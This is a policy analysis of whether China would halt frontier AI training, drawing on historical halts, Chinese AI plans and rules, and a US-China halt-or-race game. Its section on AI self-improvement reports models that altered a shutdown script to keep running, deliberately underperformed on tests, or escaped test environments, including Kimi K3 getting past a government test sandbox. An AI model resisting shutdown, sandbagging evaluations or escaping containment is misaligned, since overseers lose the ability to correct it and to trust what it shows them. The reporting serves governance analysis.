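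Leaders also tend to avoid ordering halts that they expect to fail, so their record of success overstates the state's general capacity to halt industries. For example, a government that could halt only ten of twenty industries, and knew which ten, would order halts only among those and succeed every time.

This doesn't necessarily make 3/4 too high for an order that a cautious leadership has given, since its caution would apply to AI too. That caution would make such an order less likely. But a leadership frightened by an accident might order a halt without asking whether it would work, and a record from calmer times would then be a poor guide to the result.

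The multiplication is still valid, but the first factor may rise with the second. If the 2021 halts persuaded Chinese leaders that closing an industry is quick and cheap, they may be readier to close another. If that confidence raised the chance of an AI order from 5% to 8%, the chance of a halt would be 6%, more than double the 2.5% in the first row of the table. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be zero for an industry as valuable as AI.

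Finally, political will includes keeping an order in force, but the formula covers only whether the order succeeds at first. If a halt that works at first has an even chance of lasting long enough to be useful, the 3.75% estimate falls to about 1.9%. The literature on campaigns suggests that this third factor, whether a halt lasts, deserves more attention than the 2021 halts alone would indicate.

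### Four cases outside China

The United States tried to halt a whole industry with Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Passing it took considerable political will, since three-quarters of the states had to ratify it, but the will to enforce it was much weaker. Congress paid for roughly 1,500 federal agents at the start, Maryland never passed an enforcement law of its own, and New York repealed its law in 1923.

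The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated, from records such as cirrhosis deaths, that drinking first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level and then recovered to 60–70%. Small producers could make alcohol almost anywhere, and customers still wanted it, as Chinese parents still wanted tutors. The visible failure of the ban reduced public support for it. In the Depression, politicians also wanted the jobs and taxes that legal alcohol would bring, and the states ratified repeal in December 1933. The state's low capacity to enforce the ban had weakened the will to keep it, whereas easy enforcement might strengthen that will.

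President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers judged that the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear arms, and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The government owned the laboratories and the stocks, so it didn't have to find them or persuade anyone to give up a business. Workers destroyed the stocks over the next few years.

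Even then, the halt was incomplete. Nixon extended his order to toxins in February 1970, but in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. That was a minor lapse in a program with a few sites and a president who wanted it gone, but it could be much more serious if a developer kept a copy of a dangerous AI model.

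Nixon's decision is an example of a state unilaterally giving up a military technology. But as with China's bitcoin halt, the state gave up something it did not think was decisive.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its program. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

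Soviet leaders had the capacity to close their biological weapons laboratories but lacked the will, and their control over information helped them hide this for years. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the continued work. A public commitment to halt is therefore weak evidence that a state has actually ordered one, particularly for work the state does itself.

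On 17 October 2014, the American government took the narrower step of stopping new funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous or contagious. The pause covered work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It followed a series of laboratory accidents that summer, including one that may have exposed government workers to live anthrax. The government also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

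Officials knew which laboratories they were paying, so they didn't need to search for them. But the pause didn't bind researchers with private or foreign money, and the National Institutes of Health soon made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects affected. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure to review risky proposals in advance. It had high capacity to halt the research it funded, but the exceptions showed that its political will was limited from the start.

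In these cases, states most easily halted activities they owned or funded. Chinese frontier AI falls somewhere between a Nixon-era laboratory and a Prohibition-era still, because its developers are few and known to officials, but most are private companies spending their investors' money.

### Reviews of technological restraint

Four cases are too few to show how often states give up technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued that people underestimate how often governments and inventors have delayed or abandoned promising technologies. In an online discussion, he described a list of about 160 candidate cases and said many needed much more analysis.

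His most relevant examples are military. By his count, governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. These states gave up technologies they could plausibly have regarded as strategic, sometimes because of treaties or concern about the risks, and in other cases because of cost or bureaucratic infighting.

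Maas thinks a list of cases of technological restraint is likely to be too short, because unbuilt weapons leave few traces while arms races are famous. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But some of his cases may not be restraint. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of gasoline cars, though drivers also had practical reasons to prefer them, since they went farther and took minutes to refuel.

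He is cautious about AI. Past unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and these conditions are weak or absent for AI. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the version of the essay he posted to a discussion forum, adds that he did not yet think restraint was warranted as a strategy.

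AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. China's halt of mining would hardly qualify, since its leaders saw little to gain from the industry.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three highly valuable technologies that the group investigated: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates that geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it's unclear who could have collected the value in these cases, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt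 that they show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company couldn't have kept most of the benefit of ending a pandemic sooner, whereas an AI company, or a state that wants military power, can keep much more of the benefit of AI.

The group's main finding is that social norms can restrain a technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. Regulators are blamed for approving something that goes wrong and get little credit for approving something that goes well, so they lean toward refusing. A Chinese regulator whose leadership wants faster AI development would instead have an incentive to approve, until the leadership changed its mind.

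Both projects picked cases because somebody had held back, so neither shows what share of tempting technologies governments give up. To estimate that share, a researcher would need to list the technologies that governments called strategic at some date, before looking at what happened to them, and then count how many the governments later halted. The researcher would also need to record whether each state was stopping its own program or somebody else's. In most of Maas's military cases, the state was stopping its own, so they are useful evidence about political will but much weaker evidence about whether a state could stop private developers who wanted to continue.

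## How highly Beijing ranks frontier AI, in its words and its rules

China's leaders constantly call AI a priority, but how much they would lose by halting the training of new models depends on what they want from AI. A halt would be a painful loss if they want China to build the world's most capable models. It would hurt much less, at least at first, if they mainly want diffusion, meaning the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life.

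### What the plans promise

In July 2017 the State Council published a national plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders then understood AI mostly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They did not yet see what models that write text could do, and AI seemed to them much like other industries in which state planning had worked.

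Xi backed the plan in October 2018, when he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen top officials. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that he described AI as a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its frontiers. Xi led another session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. He told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI and asked for progress in basic theory and for chips and software under Chinese control.

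The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mainly about putting AI to use. AI+ began as a slogan at a party economic conference in 2024, and Carnegie had called it a "policy meme" that signaled the leadership's ambitions without giving any ministry a task. The August plan set targets of 70% AI integration in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The plan does not mention the United States or competition, though the White House had published its own AI plan only weeks before.

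China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI nearly five times as often as the previous one. It promises to carry out AI+ in full and to speed up breakthroughs in fundamental theory and core technologies.

That January, Xi had told party officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The benefits of all three technologies came from wide use, though Xi was describing the size of the change rather than choosing a strategy.

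### Frontier models or wide use

Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks the leadership is pursuing AGI. He points out that the State Council included "general" AI models and theory among the research goals of its 2017 plan. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed with its own AGI program in April 2025. Johnson sees frontier research and diffusion as inseparable parts of one strategy, in which diffusion brings growth and public support and frontier breakthroughs would give China its own AGI.

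Kyle Chan of Brookings, by contrast, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), describes China as running several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to build them into robots and cars.

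American Affairs also emphasizes diffusion and traces the idea partly to a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Lee argued that after a scientific breakthrough, the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many engineers who find uses for it.

Johnson's evidence is weaker than it looks, because "general AI" can mean very different things. Two of his examples are contests for general AI held in Inner Mongolia and Anhui in December 2023. Both were for applications, and the Anhui contest drew more than 300 teams, most of which were very unlikely to be trying to match the human mind. He also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry asked for general-purpose models in manufacturing, but a ministry interested only in spreading the use of AI would ask for the same thing. Johnson acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term AGI in 2018 and calls Xi's 2025 remarks a "tacit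 endorsement".

Even if Beijing were firmly committed to AGI, it wouldn't necessarily have to train ever-larger language models. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute, has complained that public attention to large models has pushed basic research aside, according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025). Other Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from robots and vehicles that learn by acting in the physical world. A halt that capped the computing power used in a training run might leave much of this work unaffected. It would restrict companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai), whose chief executives say they want to reach AGI by scaling up language models.

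Chan's interpretation has a different weakness. He attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A government that lacks the resources to lead at the frontier has good reason to praise diffusion, and it might change its mind if Chinese chipmakers caught up. American Affairs argues that Beijing hasn't settled on a strategy, and cites new signs that party officials are taking superintelligence seriously.

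Government spending supports the diffusion of AI more than frontier development. The city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company one million yuan for publishing a model and five million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Several cities give AI companies vouchers toward renting computing power, typically worth $140,000 to $200,000. The largest, at $1.1 million, would help a start-up train a small model but would cover very little of a frontier model's budget. More than fifty data centers in Guizhou, a poor province that specializes in hosting them, together have about a quarter of the AI computing power of Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis.

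But private companies pay for most frontier training in China, so small subsidies can't show that officials would be content to see it stop.

Some officials and executives think China already trains too many models. In July 2025 Xi complained that local officials kept proposing projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed to develop them. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had earlier called the repeated development of foundation models, the large models that others build applications on, a huge waste of resources. If Beijing acted on these complaints, it would probably merge or close weaker developers. That would concentrate chips and engineers in the strongest companies, and China's best models might improve faster.

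### What each ambition would make a halt cost

If Beijing's aim is to spread the use of AI, halting training would leave most of the AI+ plan intact, and officials could still report progress toward the 70% and 90% targets. The harm would come later, as foreign competitors moved on to better models.

If Johnson is right, the leadership would immediately lose one of its two pillars by halting frontier AI, along with its hope of controlling AGI before or alongside the United States. It would also have to explain why a program Xi had promoted since 2018 was now too dangerous to continue.

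In practice the two ambitions are harder to separate. If Beijing had stopped frontier training in mid-2023, China would not have had R1, and local governments and state-owned companies would not have rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025. Much of the AI that China now wants to diffuse came from frontier work in the previous two years. The State Council also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to become common. Agents are improving quickly with each new generation of models, so today's versions may soon look inadequate.

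A leadership focused on spreading the use of AI would therefore lose less from a halt in 2026 than from one in 2023, because the models it could keep are much better. But it would lose more than the AI+ targets suggest, because those targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how much it can do for them.

### Warnings from the top

Xi is enthusiastic about AI but has also warned about its risks. In the January speech he said that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should prevent problems before they arise. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

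*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, collects such statements and begins with a quote from the July speech. It includes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in Davos in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would bring on a "gray rhino", a big and obvious danger that people ignore. It also includes a 2023 statement by China's ambassador to the United Nations that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

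MIRI, which wants an international halt, chose these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. The bluntest come from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has spoken of a risk of human extinction and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The officials in the collection ask for global rules, usually under the United Nations, and none proposes to stop training. The ambassador came closest when he asked for the ability to stop AI, but a government could want that ability without intending to use it.

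In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about the dangers of AI in a magazine run by the internet regulator. His views matter because a halt would probably need the cooperation of the security services. According to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Chen identified six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the regime. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives more detail:

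- Hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumors and stir up conflict cheaply.
- Attackers could find weaknesses in important computer systems more easily.
- Foreign intelligence agencies could collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.
- Chinese users could leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products.
- Other countries could restrict China's access to advanced technology.
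- Algorithms could help decide the outcome of battles.

Nearly all of these dangers come from somebody else's AI. Chen singled out American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a possible threat to critical infrastructure. A Chinese halt might even leave the country with weaker tools for finding its own security flaws. To counter these threats, Chen asked for more research into chips and software, better monitoring and faster legislation. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) described his article as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, but in it he mostly argues for developing AI under tighter security.

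### The passage on AI improving itself

The day after Chen's article appeared, the authorities released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which comes closer to the fears of people who want a halt. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this change will escape human prediction and control.

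Earlier versions were more tentative. In 2024 the drafters said only that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and sought power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. By 2026 they said self-improvement had begun.

They also cited industry reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Chinese developers have this problem too. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reported.

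The committee calls promoting AI innovation the first priority in the framework's first section, and nowhere concludes that development should stop. It also wants prompt action against risks to human survival and research toward shared rules on catastrophic risks. It counts foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's safety risks because they could cut off supplies. The framework consists of recommendations, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law.

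Still, the passage on self-improvement is relevant to whether Beijing would have the political will to halt AI. People who think fear would lead it to do so have to explain how that fear would reach the leadership. A committee that answers to one of China's most powerful regulators has put the central danger into an official document, in terms MIRI would recognize. After a serious accident, officials could point to a warning they had already published.

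### Worry about jobs

Most Chinese officials see losing control of AI as a distant danger, while unemployment is already familiar to them. For *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second two years later, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but thinks they match a wider change in opinion.

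Several of his contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where Baidu introduced driverless taxis in 2024. A taxi company complained in a public letter that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread on social media. The dispute was small, but it came when young people were struggling to find work and many employees were taking pay cuts.

The State Council's AI+ plan called for assessments of AI's risk to employment, and a standards body soon issued voluntary guidance on how to conduct them. The government promised in the five-year plan to address AI's effect on jobs. Labor officials in Beijing also publicized a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI could do the job.

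All of these measures concern the use of AI. Halting training would do little for a clerk whose employer can replace her with an existing model. A government that cared only about jobs would slow the adoption of AI and could leave frontier training alone, which is the reverse of what advocates of a halt want. Worry about jobs would favor a halt only if officials came to believe that the next generation of models would eliminate far more jobs than the current one.

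### The rule that would have burdened training

Rules show more about Beijing's priorities than speeches do, because companies have to follow the rules. The most revealing case came in April 2023, when China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and video. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November.

Carnegie reports that the draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and their models' outputs, a standard Carnegie calls effectively impossible. The data would also have had to comply with official information controls. Chinese developers, like developers elsewhere, relied on models trained on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which contain material that Chinese censors ban. Without that material, companies would have needed months longer to train new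 models, according to The Star.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the draft. Baidu, which had just released an early version of its own chatbot, and other companies lobbied more quietly. The final rules, published that July, made companies responsible for what their systems produced only if the general public could use them, which exempted models kept inside a company or laboratory. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

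The regulator proposed a burden on training and within three months shifted most of it to the release stage. This is good evidence that the leadership did not want to slow its developers in 2023. It is weaker evidence about how the leadership would treat training it considered dangerous, because the draft was meant to keep forbidden information out of chatbots, and slower development would have been a side effect.

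Regulators still control AI mainly at release, through registration of public services and tests of how models answer politically sensitive questions. Registrations rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which suggests the process has become easier. But it remains a burden for companies. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with half a dozen or more AI regulations and couldn't be sure officials would always be satisfied.

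### Four eras of tightening and loosening

Carnegie explains the softer rules of 2023 as one phase in a cycle. When Chinese leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen their control of AI companies to encourage growth. When they feel strong, they tighten it. At least until 2025, the state of the economy usually pushed them toward the same choice as their view of China's technology.

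| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, with Chinese companies leading in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on platforms; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and by American limits on chip exports | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI; AI law delayed |
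| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Promotion of AI+; mandatory labels on AI-generated content |

This theory implies that Beijing would be readiest to restrain AI when it believed that China was ahead and had room to slow down. A leadership that felt behind would be more likely to loosen the rules, even if the technology were just as dangerous. On Carnegie's account, falling behind has had that effect, although some people expect China to halt because it can't win.

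The theory rests on very few observations, though, because Carnegie describes only one full tightening. Xi was also consolidating his power in those years, and the party was preparing for its centenary, so the leadership had other reasons to be strict.

Even at its strictest, Beijing limited only the release and use of AI. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, platforms had to disclose how they selected content and let users switch off personalization. Under the rules on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023, services had to label synthetic media and check users' real names. Developers could still train whatever models they liked, even while other regulators were fining the platforms that employed them.

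Officials now pay closer attention to DeepSeek itself. Provincial authorities reportedly screen investors who want to meet its managers and have told recruiters to leave its staff alone. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. Governments do this to protect something valuable, and none of these measures restrains training. But they would make a halt easier to enforce, since Beijing already seems to be keeping track of some leading researchers, as Barnett suggested.

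### Chips, cars and chatbots

Beijing has held back training most directly through its policy on chips. In the summer of 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Over the following months, the press reported that officials had told large Chinese companies to stop ordering some Nvidia products, and that data centers with state funding had to use Chinese chips. The city of Beijing applies gentler pressure by refunding 40% of the cost of renting computing power if it is Chinese-made and 30% if it is foreign-made.

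Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied about 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. American export controls explain much of the change. But Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, so a company that gives up Nvidia chips under official pressure will find it harder to train models. In 2025, Carnegie thought a shortage of advanced chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model.

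Beijing has therefore been willing to slow frontier training for something it values more, a supply of chips that no foreign government can withhold. This suggests that it does not always put having the best possible model first. But officials accept the delay because they expect to gain those chips, which they could use to train larger models later. A halt ordered for safety would impose the same delay without that benefit.

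Visible harm has prompted restrictions on particular products, much as it did with high-speed trains. In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed their approval of self-driving systems that carmakers were preparing to mass-produce. This limited the release of one application, but companies could keep developing the technology.

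In December 2025 Beijing published draft rules that set tighter limits on chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft forbade companies to design such services to replace social contact. Companies would have had to build emotional profiles of their users so that they could step in if someone seemed likely to harm themselves. The drafters also tried again to regulate training data, by requiring companies to train these chatbots only on government-approved information. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents that users had customized. Beijing was prepared to see popular products disappear, but the restriction applied to one kind of service and left general-purpose models available.

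The rules on AI agents deal more directly with loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists it as a security risk. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which relays a Reuters report, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a safety standard for agents that, unlike the September framework, would be mandatory.

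The policy covers how developers build agents as well as how people use them, so it goes further into development than the rules on chatbots. But its purpose is to make agents safe enough for wider use, which is one of the aims of AI+. Chinese officials generally regard AI as a powerful technology that standards and supervision can control. As long as they believe that, they will see a safety problem as a reason for another standard and a halt as unnecessary.

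### The missing AI law

China has no comprehensive national law on AI, though officials have been discussing one since the crackdown years. The leadership put it off after ChatGPT appeared and adjusted existing rules instead. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes some provisions on AI.

Progress on a full law has been slow. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only further research on AI legislation. In May the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, but the 14 drafts it planned to submit to legislators, listed in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), did not include an AI law. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported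 that a vice-minister of justice made a similar promise that month and grouped the AI law with one to promote drones and other low-flying aircraft.

On 4 November, the day after a press conference by the planning agency, Caixin reported that China still had no unified AI law but would speed up the legislation. Two days later, legislators adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. On AI, they ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China had proposed, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

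The delay suggests caution about burdening the industry, but it wouldn't prevent a halt. The government shut down cryptocurrency mining and commercial tutoring in 2021 with notices and directives, and the State Council could stop AI training the same way. A law would matter more for keeping a halt in force, because it would give inspectors a stable basis for entering data centers after the first campaign ended. In his September article, Chen asked for legislation that covers research and development as well as use. Officials have so far described the planned law mainly as a way to promote the industry, and they haven't said whether it would let regulators refuse permission for a training run.

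## How competition with the United States affects the will to halt

When Beijing closed the bitcoin mines, much of the business moved to the United States. Chinese leaders thought mining was nearly worthless, so American companies gained nothing that Beijing wanted. The tutoring ban had even less to do with foreign rivals, since it made no other state stronger. In both cases Beijing could decide by weighing the harms and benefits at home.

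China can't decide to halt frontier AI the way it would a disfavored industry, because it has to consider what the United States will do. If China stopped training new models unilaterally, whatever its rivals did, American companies would keep improving theirs and China would fall further behind every month. In a reciprocal halt, China would stop on condition that the United States stopped too, and the gap between them might stay about the same. China's leaders could therefore refuse a unilateral halt but still agree to a reciprocal one.

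### A game with two states

Suppose China and the United States each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to halt frontier training or to race. Each state gets 3 if both halt, 1 if both race and 0 if it halts while the other races. These numbers are arbitrary. The argument depends on what a state gets for racing while the other halts, which people disagree about, so the table shows China's payoffs with two possible values for it.

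| | United States halts | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China halts** | 3 | 0 |
| **China races** | 2.5 or 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will halt. Halting is then worth 3*p* to China on average. If racing alone is worth 2.5, racing has an average value of 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 1.5*p*. Halting is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + 1.5*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. At a 50% chance, halting would be worth 1.5 and racing 1.75, so China would race. At 80%, halting would be worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so it would halt.

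If China's payoff from racing alone is 4, its expected payoff from racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the United States halts. This is always one more than its expected payoff from halting, so China should race even if it is certain that the United States will halt.

With the lower payoff, two governments that both want a halt can still race because each doubts the other, and reassurance would be enough to prevent this. With the higher payoff, each government gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own, so an agreement has to make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheater in time, and the other state then resumes racing, so the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating yields 4 − 3*q* on average and complying yields 3, so a chance of detection above one in three deters cheating.

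Halting alone is a mistake in both versions, because a state that expects its rival to race gets a payoff of 0 by halting and 1 by racing. Halting alone would make sense only for a government that feared its own AI developers more than it feared falling behind.

### Which payoffs each side believes in

People who want a halt generally think a country does worse by racing alone than by halting together with others. In the extreme case, which Tegmark calls a "suicide race", the winner loses as much as everyone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty that MIRI would like the United States and China to lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the United States' lead, but they think racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter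 than people at every mental task, is more dangerous.

President Trump seems to see little danger in AI. In September 2026 he called the fears about it a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China, Mint reported. If there is no danger, a state that races while its rivals halt wins. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also want the United States to go as fast as possible, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They see a danger in AI systems that resist shutdown, but think hostile governments would never honor limits on a technology so important to their power.

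Chris McGuire attributes similar payoffs to Beijing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He is at the Council on Foreign Relations and led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council. He thinks the Chinese government worries mainly about falling further behind the United States and will keep racing while it believes it can catch up.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, made a different point on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That is a claim about *p*. A government that would gladly halt alongside China, but thought China very unlikely to halt, could say the same thing. Outsiders can't tell such a government from one that wouldn't halt even if China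 did, because both would be racing.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In it he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

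China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but wanted to use restrictions to widen the American lead. China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, The Straits Times reported, and a foreign ministry spokesman accused the executives of "fearmongering".

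Beijing firmly rejected Amodei's proposal, but he had not offered China a reciprocal halt. He had asked for a slower American industry and measures to slow China by force, which would have kept China in second place or pushed it further back. The commerce ministry responded as if he spoke for Washington, but he did not. Beijing's reaction shows that it won't accept restraint on those terms, but not how it would respond to equal ones. In the same editorial, China Daily said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

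In remarks published in early December, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong responded to newer essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who both said their companies had slowed some of their own development. Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Gao Wen, the government adviser who had called development "paramount", did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation. Xue Lan, the moderator, was more cautious but did not ask for a halt either.

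Gao and Gong said a general slowdown was unnecessary, not that China had to keep going because the United States would. If the leadership agrees with them, even a guaranteed American halt wouldn't lead China to stop, because Beijing would see no danger large enough to justify it. But Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI accidents, and the panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps to build its own successors. A series of bad reports could change such views.

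### Washington's refusal to slow down

At a summit of Pacific economies chaired by Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything to "control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his administration's term for AI). He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

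As long as Trump holds to this position, the United States will not halt, and any Chinese halt would be unilateral. Even a Chinese leader who believed that racing alone had a payoff of only 2.5 would put *p*, the probability that the United States also halts, far below two-thirds.

American policy has been less consistent than Trump's speeches. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, says that his administration, despite its dislike of regulation, built a secret licensing system for the most capable models within a few months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's most capable models, and the company withdrew them for weeks. Although this stopped only releases and not training, it shows that Washington can turn quickly against a company it values. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to think American policy could change.

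### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. In 2024 they held one round of talks and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI risk again in Beijing in May 2026. Around the start of September, Chinese state television posted two conditions for the next talks, quoted in translation by the Center for American Progress: the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

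On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Nearly two months on, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

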